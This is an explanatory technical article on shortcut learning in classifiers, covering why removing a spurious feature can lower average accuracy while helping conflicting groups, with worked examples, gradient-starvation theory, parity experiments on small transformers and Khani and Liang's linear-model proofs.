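# Why removing a shortcut can lower a model's accuracy, and which groups bear the cost

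## Shortcuts, minority examples and three ways of removing a feature

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as whether a photograph shows a cow or a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Engineers make one by adjusting a model until its outputs match the labels on a large set of training examples. The model can pick up any pattern that improves the match, including patterns unrelated to the task, which researchers call shortcuts. Removing a shortcut often lowers the model's accuracy, and the effect is usually uneven, with accuracy falling sharply for some groups of examples or people and rising for others. Which groups lose accuracy depends on how good the remaining evidence is and on how the engineers removed the shortcut, since "removal" can mean several quite different operations.

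### Shortcuts and core features

The standard example of a shortcut is using grass to recognize cows. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a model that detects grass can identify cows fairly well. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and did not include "cow". If 98% of the cow pictures in a dataset show grass, as in an example from *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024), a model can reach 98% accuracy by detecting grass and still miss every cow on a road.

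Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, and their results suggest that backgrounds don't explain all of its errors. It mislabelled 19% of pictures from the training sites and 41% from new sites. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate for new sites was still more than twice as high.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label on most training examples but is not what the task is about. A *core feature* determines the label, or carries real evidence about it, in every group of examples. For the label "cow", grass is a shortcut and the animal's shape is a core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on test data resembling the training data and fails on data that differ systematically.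 Other authors speak of spurious correlations, or of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers generally use all these terms informally.

A model does not always use a shortcut that is present in its training data. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training set. They then tested on images that paired every digit equally often with every colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50%, against 96% for one trained on images without the match. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although digit and colour predicted each other equally well in training. Nam and colleagues conclude that a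 shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

### Aligned and conflicting examples

With two labels and two values of the shortcut, every example falls into one of four groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built such a dataset from microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue. The images came from two hospitals whose slides have different colour casts, and the hospital's colour served as the shortcut:

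| | Colour of the first hospital | Colour of the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue | 49% (aligned) | 1% (conflicting) |
| Cancerous tissue | 1% (conflicting) | 49% (aligned) |

The shortcut points to the correct label on *aligned examples* and to the wrong one on *conflicting examples*. Nam and colleagues introduced the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" for these.

Delzer and Bender trained an image network on 800 of these pictures, including eight from each conflicting group. It labelled all 800 correctly, evidently by memorising the sixteen conflicting pictures. It scored 99.0% on 200 validation pictures with the same proportions of each group. On a test set with 1,700 pictures from each of the four groups, it averaged 55.3%, little better than guessing, and scored 9.2% on its worst group. The validation score was high despite this weakness because only four of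 the 200 pictures were conflicting.

*Average accuracy* is the share of correct answers over all examples, so the largest groups dominate it. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and shortcut value. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) helped make this second measure standard. Removing a shortcut often moves the two measures in opposite directions.

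### Two meanings of "minority"

In this literature, "the minority" often means the conflicting examples, which are usually few. In everyday speech and in research on fairness, it means a demographic group with few people in the data, whether or not the shortcut misleads on them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish the two uses in *Change is Hard*. Work on shortcuts defines groups by attribute and label together (such as women with pneumonia), while work on fairness may define them by the attribute alone (such as women).

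The meanings overlap when the shortcut is itself a demographic attribute such as gender or race, a case that *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists among the known sources of error. Sagawa and colleagues used photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, and they were both conflicting examples and a recognisable group of people. A conventionally trained network had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. The smallest group need not be the one with the lowest accuracy, so *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines minority groups by their size in the training data and the worst group by test accuracy.

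Removing a shortcut can help conflicting examples while harming most of a small demographic group. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of chest X-rays that they had deliberately skewed. In their training sample, 90% of the women had pneumonia, 90% of the men did not, and 30% of all patients had it, which implies that women made up a quarter of the sample. Nine in ten women were aligned examples, for whom a visible sign of sex pointed to the right diagnosis. A network that could no longer use that sign would probably miss more of the women who were ill and raise fewer false alarms about the few healthy women, who were conflicting examples.

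### Deletion, erasure and independence

*Deletion* removes the feature from the input before training. For example, engineers remove identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" from the comments used to train a toxicity model, or cut the backgrounds out of photographs. Other features that correlate with the deleted one remain. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) study this operation, which leaves the core features untouched.

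*Erasure* works on the *representation*, the vector of internal values from which a model's last layer makes its prediction. The usual method finds a direction in that vector space along which examples with and without the shortcut differ, and flattens the space along it. If *h* is the representation and *v* a vector of length one in the shortcut's direction, the new representation is

h′ = h − (v · h) v.

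Delzer and Bender tested a version that also adds back a constant, so that every example looks like a typical one without the shortcut. They warn that the method preserves performance only if the directions of the core feature and the shortcut are roughly at right angles. The projection leaves 80% of the core feature's length if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.6, but only 44% if it is 0.9.

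Delzer and Bender's results with this method varied widely. On the tissue images, erasing the hospital's colour raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 62.6%. On celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the shortcut, erasure raised it only from 38.2% to 38.8%, perhaps because gender shows in many facial details and no single direction captures them all. Both results are somewhat uncertain, because the settings were chosen using only two validation pictures per conflicting group.

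A change inside the network may also fail to remove a cue's influence if it is made in too late a layer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran image classifiers on pairs of pictures, one with a visual cue such as a background and one without it. At one layer after another, they copied the internal values at the cue's location from the cue-free run into the original run. In early layers, this reproduced most of the effect of deleting the cue from the picture. In later layers it did little, because information about the cue had already spread to other locations. This intervention is more local than flattening a direction of the whole representation, but it shows why editing the network is not equivalent to editing the picture.

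*Independence* limits how much a model's representations (or predictions) can differ between examples that have the shortcut and those that lack it. During training, engineers add a penalty that grows with any such difference. *Marginal invariance* requires the same distribution in every group, while *class-conditional invariance* requires it only among examples with the same label. Fairness researchers call the corresponding conditions on predictions demographic parity and equalised odds, respectively.

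The choice between them matters when the shortcut and the label are correlated. A perfect predictor of pneumonia would flag 90% of the women in Makar's sample and 10% of the men, which violates marginal invariance. Differences in the *base rate*, the share of positive labels within a group, therefore set a minimum error for any predictor that satisfies marginal invariance. Makar and colleagues get around this by giving each example with label *y* and shortcut value *v* the weight P(y)P(v)/P(y,v), which makes label and shortcut independent in the weighted data. In the table of tissue images, an aligned example would have a weight of about 0.5 and a conflicting one a weight of 25.

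The independence penalty with weights scored 0.85 on X-rays with the same skew as the training data and 0.75 on X-rays without that skew. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Without weights, the penalty scored 0.75 and 0.70. Weights with an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's parameters scored 0.86 and 0.69. The accuracy on skewed data therefore seems to come mostly from the weights. On unskewed data, replacing the ordinary penalty with the independence penalty raised the score from 0.69 to 0.75.

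### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and the arithmetic is the author's own. Half of all examples have a positive label. A core feature matches the label 75% of the time, and a shortcut matches it 90% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent.

The core feature favours its label by odds of 3 to 1, and the shortcut favours its label by 9 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of the shortcut's label, so the best possible predictor with access to both features always follows the shortcut. After a clean deletion, only the core feature is left, and it is right 75% of the time in every group.

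| Examples | Share | Both features | Core feature only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 100% | 75% | −25 |
| Conflicting | 10% | 0% | 75% | +75 |
| All | 100% | 90% | 75% | −15 |

Accuracy falls by 25 points on the majority and rises by 75 on the minority. Because the majority is nine times as large, average accuracy drops by 15 points, even though worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 75%. The drop doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake in removing the feature, and no better training method would recover the 15 points without using the feature.

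Whether removing the shortcut lowers average accuracy depends on the share *q* of examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. A predictor that follows the shortcut has an accuracy of 1 − *q*, while one that uses the core feature has an accuracy of 75% whatever the value of *q*. When *q* is above one quarter, removal therefore raises average accuracy as well as accuracy on the conflicting examples. On a test set with equal groups, for example, it would raise the average from 50% to 75%.

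### Why accuracy falls

Khani and Liang list three explanations for a drop in accuracy, two from earlier work and one of their own. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the paper matches each explanation with a remedy.

In the worked example, removing the shortcut lowers accuracy because the core features are weak. The Stanford AI Lab's account uses a blurred photograph in which the object is hard to make out and the background supplies information that the object does not. Better evidence, such as sharper pictures, would remedy this. If the core feature in the example matched the label 95% of the time, the best predictor would follow it anyway, and removing the shortcut would not lower accuracy.

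Removal can also corrupt the core features. For example, suppose a model names the sport in a picture, and an attempt to remove the athlete's gender also damages the barbell and weights, which were the real evidence. Avoiding this requires a more precise method of removal, and sharper pictures would not help. If an erasure in the worked example lowered the core feature's reliability from 75% to 60%, the aligned examples would lose 40 points instead of 25, and the conflicting examples, which the removal was meant to help, would gain 60 instead of 75.

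Khani and Liang add that removing a shortcut changes the model's inductive bias. A model with more adjustable parameters than training examples can fit the training labels perfectly in many ways, and its *inductive bias* is whatever determines which fit training produces. Removing the shortcut leads to a different fit, which gives different predictions for kinds of variation that the training data never contained. Accuracy can then fall even if the core features determine the label exactly and the removal leaves them intact. Khani and Liang prove this for linear models and test it on paired digits, celebrity photographs and toxic comments. Groups will gain or lose accuracy depending on the unseen variation they contain. The remedy is more varied training data, which leaves fewer kinds of variation where predictions depend on the inductive bias.

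## Learning the majority first: small transformers on a parity task

How much accuracy a model loses when a shortcut is removed depends partly on how much it has learned about the core feature. Often it has learned little, even though the core feature was present in every training example. Training works by correcting errors, and an easy shortcut eliminates most of them before the model has learned much else.

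### Why the learning signal fades

Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest and how steeply it rises. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. An example changes the model more when its gradient is larger, and hardly at all when its gradient is near zero.

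Suppose that the label *y* is +1 or −1, and that the model predicts it from the sign of a score f(x). The *margin* m = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the model's confidence. The standard loss for this kind of task is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient is

∇loss = −σ(−m) · y ∇f(x), where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It shrinks exponentially as the margin grows:

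| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Factor σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.13 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Suppose a network has so far learned only the shortcut, on data with 90% aligned and 10% conflicting examples. The aligned examples increase its reliance on the shortcut, while the conflicting ones reduce it. These effects cancel when the network gives the shortcut's label a probability of 90%, because the factor is then 0.1 for each aligned example and 0.9 for each conflicting one. Training on every example still strengthens the core feature, but the average factor has dropped from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If only 1% of the examples are conflicting, it drops to 0.02.

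A large network can also reduce the remaining loss by memorising the conflicting examples, as Delzer and Bender's network evidently did with its sixteen conflicting pictures. The margins then become large in both groups, and almost no loss remains to drive learning of the core feature.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured these gradients in a model that labelled online comments as toxic or not. The majority's gradients quickly vanished. The gradients for the minority, toxic comments about Black people, started high and decayed later, as one would expect if the network was memorising those comments.

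Li and colleagues compared this model with a generative classifier, which learns to predict the comment from the label instead of the label from the comment. The generative classifier's loss depends on every word in the comment, so a single cue cannot bring it close to zero. Its gradients stayed about equally large in both groups. With the same architecture and number of parameters, it had higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary classifier (61.4% against 35.7%) but lower average accuracy (79.8% against 91.4%). The two models differ in more than their gradients, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't show that the gradients alone caused the difference in accuracy.

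### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

Parts of this account date to 2018, when *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a case where one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. The network soon predicts the label from the frequent feature, so it learns the rarer one more slowly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features of different strengths. It defines feature 1 as starving feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger weakens the trained network's response to feature 2. In symbols, dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, where z₂ is the response to feature 2 and s₁ is the strength of feature 1. It proves that this happens under the logistic loss whenever feature 1 is stronger and the features overlap slightly in the examples that carry them. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function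 of its parameters, which is a good approximation only for very wide networks.

An experiment in the same paper shows the harm a clean deletion can do. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images.

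| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, coloured images | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary training, grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Penalty on large scores, coloured images | 70.0% | 68.4% |

Removing the colour lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the training images and raised it by 49 points on images where colour usually misled. The network had probably memorised some images, because an accuracy of 91.1% is higher than colour alone could produce, so some of the 18 points would probably not have carried over to new images.

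*Gradient Starvation* proposes the penalty in the last row and calls it spectral decoupling. It discourages large scores, which keeps the margins from growing too far. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes. On the celebrity photographs, a version of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The result on digits is somewhat inflated because the experimenters chose the settings using the test images.

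*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make full use of it. In one experiment, they joined pictures of a handwritten zero or one to pictures of a car or truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping in a random vehicle had essentially no effect on their outputs, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone scored 95.4%.

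Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex ones predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on these data ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on average. With the simple feature removed, they scored 100%, because it had kept them from learning the complex ones. An ideal predictor, by contrast, never benefits from losing a feature.

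*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions for this kind of neglect in a two-layer network. In the first steps of training, a shortcut's influence on the output grows in proportion to its squared magnitude and to how much more often it occurs with one label than with the other. If the shortcut is also much less noisy than the core feature, the network's output on the majority soon depends almost entirely on the shortcut. The proof uses squared error as the loss, so the effect is not limited to the logistic loss.

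The neglect of core features can affect much of a network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of image networks that shared some of their layers, one on clean pictures and the other on pictures with a shortcut. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. The early layers contributed mainly by encoding the shortcut, and the deeper ones mainly by losing core features that would have been useful on clean pictures. In many networks, however, enough of the core feature survives that engineers can recover it by retraining only the last layer.

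### A proof for the XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut can suppress a core feature in a fully nonlinear network. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone carries any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The two-layer network sees fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them.

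At first, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the XOR rule both grow exponentially. The shortcut has a large head start because it correlates with the label by itself. The network soon predicts the label from the third number alone, so its margins are large and positive on aligned examples and about equally large and negative on conflicting ones. As the aligned margins grow, the factor σ(−m) slows the growth of the shortcut's weights and exponentially suppresses the growth of the XOR weights.

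The theorem describes accuracy after roughly the amount of training that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As *d* grows, this accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. The proof requires conflicting examples to become rarer as *d* grows, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*.

If λ stays fixed, the core feature may catch up with the shortcut. In simulations with *d* = 100 and a large enough share of conflicting examples, several neurons began to learn the XOR rule around step 500. The network ended up with separate groups of neurons for XOR and the shortcut, and never fully forgot the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that discarding some aligned examples, a common way to balance a dataset, should make the network learn the shortcut more slowly at first.

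### The parity experiments

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) studied small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a task where balanced data gave the worst results for most of the two-layer networks. A transformer processes a sequence in layers, each with one or more *attention heads* that control how much information each position takes from the others.

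The transformers received five whole numbers between 0 and 19 and had to determine whether their sum was odd or even (its parity). The shortcut was the parity of the largest number. In the sequence 3, 8, 14, 7, 2, the sum (34) and the largest number (14) are both even, so the example is aligned. Changing the 2 to a 1 makes the sum odd but leaves the largest number unchanged, so the new example is conflicting.

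Chou and Hoang varied the fraction *r* of aligned examples among 16,384 training sequences. At *r* = 0.5 the shortcut is useless, as it would be after balancing the data. At *r* = 0.9 it gives the right answer for 90% of the examples, and the other 1,640 or so conflict with it. For each setting they trained 30 networks for 15,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and other random choices.

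A run counted as generalising if, at any of the checks every 100 epochs, the network was right on all 2,048 conflicting examples in a separate test set. Memorisation could hardly achieve this, as there are 3.2 million possible sequences. The share of runs that generalised was:

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
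| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At *r* = 0.9, all the networks quickly became almost perfect on aligned examples and almost always wrong on conflicting ones. The one-layer networks stayed that way in all but one of 60 runs, which generalised. In most of the two-layer networks, accuracy on conflicting examples later rose to 100%, sometimes after a few hundred epochs and sometimes after more than 10,000. Their average accuracy on aligned examples was still about 99% at the end of training. The minority therefore gained with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority, which is possible here because the core rule determines every label exactly.

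The effect of *r* also appeared with other shortcuts and labels. When the shortcut was the parity of the first number, the two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs. In another version, the networks had to find the sum's remainder after division by three, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, which is right a third of the time by chance. The same type of network generalised in 0% of runs at *r* = 0.33, but in 90% at *r* = 0.5 and 93% at *r* = 0.15, where the shortcut was usually wrong. Generalisation apparently depended on how far *r* was from chance, in either direction.

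The advantage of a second layer was less consistent. When the task used remainders after division by three and the shortcut was the largest number, a network with one layer and one head did best, generalising in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network exceeded 27%.

Balanced data did not hinder learning in an easier version of the parity task, which used numbers from 0 to 10. The two-layer, two-head networks generalised in all ten runs at every value of *r*, including 0.5. Task difficulty may therefore explain the difference from the XOR model, where the core rule involves only two numbers and a network can learn it without help. Chou and Hoang only compared datasets, so their experiments do not show how established balancing methods, such as giving conflicting examples more weight, would perform.

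### The saturation hypothesis

Chou and Hoang attribute the benefit of imbalance to *shortcut saturation*. When *r* is high, a network soon fits the aligned examples so well that their gradients become very small. It keeps getting the conflicting examples wrong, so their gradients stay large. In a network with enough capacity, these large gradients eventually reorganise the attention heads to compute the parity of the whole sum. With balanced data, neither group's gradients dominate, and the reorganisation does not begin.

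Chou and Hoang's main evidence is the ratio between the gradients from conflicting and aligned examples at the end of training. At *r* = 0.5 it was about 1. At *r* = 0.9 it averaged 8.8 in networks with one layer and one head, 16.8 with two layers and two heads, and 26.7 with two layers and one head. A few extreme runs inflated the last average, and the median for those networks was 12.1. They regard r/(1 − r), which is 9 at *r* = 0.9, as a minimum that follows from the number of examples in each group.

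One would also expect a ratio of 9 from a network that is stuck. In the hypothetical network described earlier, the pushes from the two groups cancelled when each conflicting example had nine times the factor of an aligned one. The one-layer, one-head networks fit this description well. Their two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and none of the networks generalised. So large gradients from the conflicting examples are not enough for a network to learn the core rule.

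The higher ratios in two-layer networks need a further explanation. Chou and Hoang suggest that the reorganisation shrinks the gradients from aligned examples. If so, part of the ratio results from generalisation and cannot have caused it, especially as the ratios were measured at the end of training, after the successful runs had generalised.

The attention heads provide more evidence of the same kind. At the end of training with *r* = 0.9, the one-layer, one-head networks directed 99% of their attention to the largest number in a sample sequence. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the figure was 22% in runs that had generalised and 62% in the others. Successful networks had evidently come to rely less on the shortcut, but these figures do not show why.

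Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave direct interventions to future work. One such intervention would be to scale down the gradients from conflicting examples at *r* = 0.9 and see whether the networks still generalise.

The results also fit another explanation. The sum and the largest number have the same parity whenever the other four numbers add up to an even number. A network that has learned the shortcut can therefore reach the core rule by learning to correct it, which requires the parity of only four numbers. A network trained on balanced data has to find the parity of all five at once, and hardly any partial rule does better than chance. On this account, the shortcut helps because it is a step towards the answer, unlike many real shortcuts, such as grass in pictures of cows.

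### Networks that lose the core rule again

Some networks learned the core rule and then lost it. The results above are for a *weight decay* of 0.1; weight decay controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters at each step. When Chou and Hoang raised it to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks still reached 100% on conflicting examples at *r* = 0.9. But 15 of the 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's accuracy. The generalisation rate was 70% by the original definition, but only six networks, or 20%, kept the core rule.

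With the lower weight decay, one single-layer, two-head network's accuracy on conflicting examples rose to 99.95% near epoch 2,400 and then dropped to 3%. Nobody had removed a feature or changed the data in any of these runs.

Late collapses also occur on tasks without a designed shortcut. In *grokking*, a network's test accuracy stays low long after it has fit its training data perfectly, then suddenly rises. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, ran two standard grokking experiments far longer than usual. In one, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. In the other, a transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, also lost its ability to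 generalise. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the same pattern in a network with the GPT2 architecture, an early design for language models.

Prakash and Martin link the collapse to a few abnormally strong patterns that appear in the network's weights late in training. In the digit network, some of these patterns resembled individual digits, which suggests the network had begun to memorise particular training images.

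The collapses in the two sets of experiments probably have different causes. In the digit network, the collapse was severe without weight decay and slight with it, whereas many of the parity networks relapsed under the higher weight decay.

A late drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that removing a feature caused it. Accuracy can also collapse when engineers repeatedly project a feature out of a representation. If the network keeps training during this process, they need a comparison run of the same length without the removal to tell whether the removal or the training caused the collapse.

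## Deleting the feature from the input: paired digits, celebrity photos and toxic comments

In 2020, Khani and Liang proved when deleting a shortcut raises a linear model's error, even though the core features determine the label exactly. In their experiments on three datasets, deleting the shortcut lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On the two image datasets, accuracy fell for the groups where the shortcut agreed with the label and rose for all the groups where it conflicted.

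### Why a model uses a redundant feature

The proof compares two linear models. Each example has *d* core features, in a vector z. The label is a number y = θ·z, and the shortcut is another number s = β·z, where θ and β are fixed weight vectors. Neither has noise, so s adds no information to z. The *core model* predicts y from z alone, while the *full model* also uses s, with weight w.

The training set has fewer than *d* examples, so many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds this solution in linear regression if all the weights start at zero.

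With so few examples, some directions of variation never occur in training. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training examples span (the seen directions), so that I − Π projects onto the unseen ones. The training data determine how the label changes along the seen directions and give no information about the rest. The core model's weights are therefore

θ_core = Πθ,

which are correct along the seen directions and zero along the unseen ones.

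The full model can use s to account for part of the label. For a given w, the remaining part is y − ws = (θ − wβ)·z, and the smallest weights on z that fit it are Π(θ − wβ). Training then chooses w to minimise

|Πθ − wΠβ|² + w².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (θ·Πβ) / (1 + β·Πβ).

The full model thus uses the shortcut whenever θ and β overlap along the seen directions. The shortcut is redundant, but putting weight on both s and z gives a smaller sum of squared weights than using z alone.

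Since s = β·z, the full model is equivalent to a model with weights on z alone:

θ_full = Πθ + w(I − Π)β.

The two models agree along the seen directions. Along the unseen ones, the core model's weights are zero and the full model's are *w* times the shortcut's weights. The training data support neither choice, and either can be closer to the truth.

### An example with three features

Suppose θ = [2, 2, 2] and β = [1, 2, −2], and the only training example is z = [1, 0, 0], with s = 1 and y = 2. The core model learns the weights [2, 0, 0], whose squares add up to 4. For the full model, the formula gives w = 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The full model fits the example with weights [1, 0, 0] on z and 1 on s, whose squares add up to only 2.

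| Weights on new examples | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full model, with s written out | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Core model | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The full model happens to be right about the second feature and badly wrong about the third. Deleting the shortcut, which leaves the core model, therefore raises squared error from 0 to 4 in a group whose members vary only in the second feature, by one unit, and lowers it from 16 to 4 in a group that varies only in the third.

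For a general group, let Σᵢⱼ be the average of zᵢzⱼ over its members. The full model's error is 16Σ₃₃ and the core model's is 4Σ₂₂ + 8Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃, so deletion helps when

Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃.

If the two features vary equally and independently, deletion reduces the error from 16 to 8. The original prints the condition as 2Σ₂₃ + 3Σ₂₂ ≤ Σ₃₃ and swaps the two groups in the accompanying sentence. The Stanford AI Lab's account repeats the swap. The printed condition and the swap both conflict with the weights in the example, which are correct.

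### The general condition

Khani and Liang's main result, Proposition 1, gives the condition for any θ, β, training set and test group. Write θ⊥ and β⊥ for the parts of θ and β along the unseen directions. The full model's error minus the core model's is

w² (β⊥·Σβ⊥) − 2w (θ⊥·Σβ⊥).

The weight on the shortcut that would give the lowest error for the group is

t = (θ⊥·Σβ⊥) / (β⊥·Σβ⊥).

Training sets the weight to w based on the seen directions, and deletion sets it to zero. Deletion raises the error for a given group exactly when w is closer to t than zero is, meaning that w lies between 0 and 2t.

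Because t depends on Σ, it differs between groups. In the three-feature example, t is 1 for the group that varies in the second feature, which is the weight learned in training. For the group that varies in the third feature, t is −1, so a weight of zero is better for that group than a weight of 1.

### Balanced data

Balancing a dataset so that the shortcut occurs equally often with every label is a common precaution, but it does not guarantee that deleting the shortcut is safe. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the shortcut s equals 1 on every training and test example, so it carries no information about the label y. The weights are θ = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β = [1, 1, −1, −1], and the training examples are [1, 0, 0, 0] with y = 1 and [0, 1, 0, 0] with y = 0.

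The full model still gives the shortcut a weight of 1/3, because even a constant input helps it fit the data with smaller weights. On new examples, its effective weights are [1, 0, −1/3, −1/3], while the core model's are [1, 0, 0, 0]. The first two test examples below come from the paper. The last two, added here, show the opposite case.

| Test example | s | y | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
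| [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| [0, −2, 1, −4] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [−1, −1, 1, −4] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Deletion lowers the error on the first pair and raises it on the second, although both pairs have the same values of s and y. We therefore cannot predict whether deletion will help from statistics about the shortcut and the label alone. Khani and Liang prove that one can build such cases for any list of shortcut values and labels, unless the label is a constant multiple of the shortcut, in which case deletion never helps.

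Deleting the shortcut is safe if the label and the shortcut depend on entirely different core features and the test data vary equally and independently in every direction. The first condition alone is not enough. When both hold, the total overlap θ·β is zero, so a positive overlap along the seen directions implies an equal negative one along the unseen directions, and the weight learned in training has the wrong sign for the unseen directions.

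### Paired digits and celebrity photographs

Khani and Liang then tested small neural networks with 128 hidden units, which the proofs do not cover. They trained each network on 1,000 labelled examples and averaged the results over 50 runs.

The first dataset, Double-MNIST, consists of pairs of handwritten digits. The label is the left digit, and the shortcut is the right digit, which matches the left one in 90% of pairs. The second uses celebrity photographs from CelebA. The label is whether the person wears lipstick, and the shortcut is whether they wear earrings.

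| Group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paired digits, all** | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | −0.6 |
| Same digit (aligned) | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | −1.8 |
| Different digits (conflicting) | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | +10.7 |
| **Celebrities, all** | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | −1.0 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings (aligned) | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | −3.4 |
| Both (aligned) | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | −10.9 |
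| Only lipstick (conflicting) | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | +5.6 |
| Only earrings (conflicting) | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | +25.8 |

Accuracy rose in all three conflicting groups, and worst-group accuracy rose on both datasets. In the celebrity photos, losses in the two aligned groups lowered the average by 3.5 points, while gains in the two conflicting groups raised it by 2.5. The largest loss was among people with both lipstick and earrings, the group the full model had classified most accurately. The deletion narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 62 points to 26.

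The images still showed the supposedly deleted features. The Stanford AI Lab's account explains that the experimenters appended the earring annotation to the pixels as one extra number and tuned a multiplier that set its size. The core model did not receive this number, but the photographs still showed the earrings. The right-hand digits also stayed in the pictures, which probably explains why the core model still did much better on matching pairs than on mismatched ones (94.8% against 64.1%). A network that used only the left digit would have scored about the same on both.

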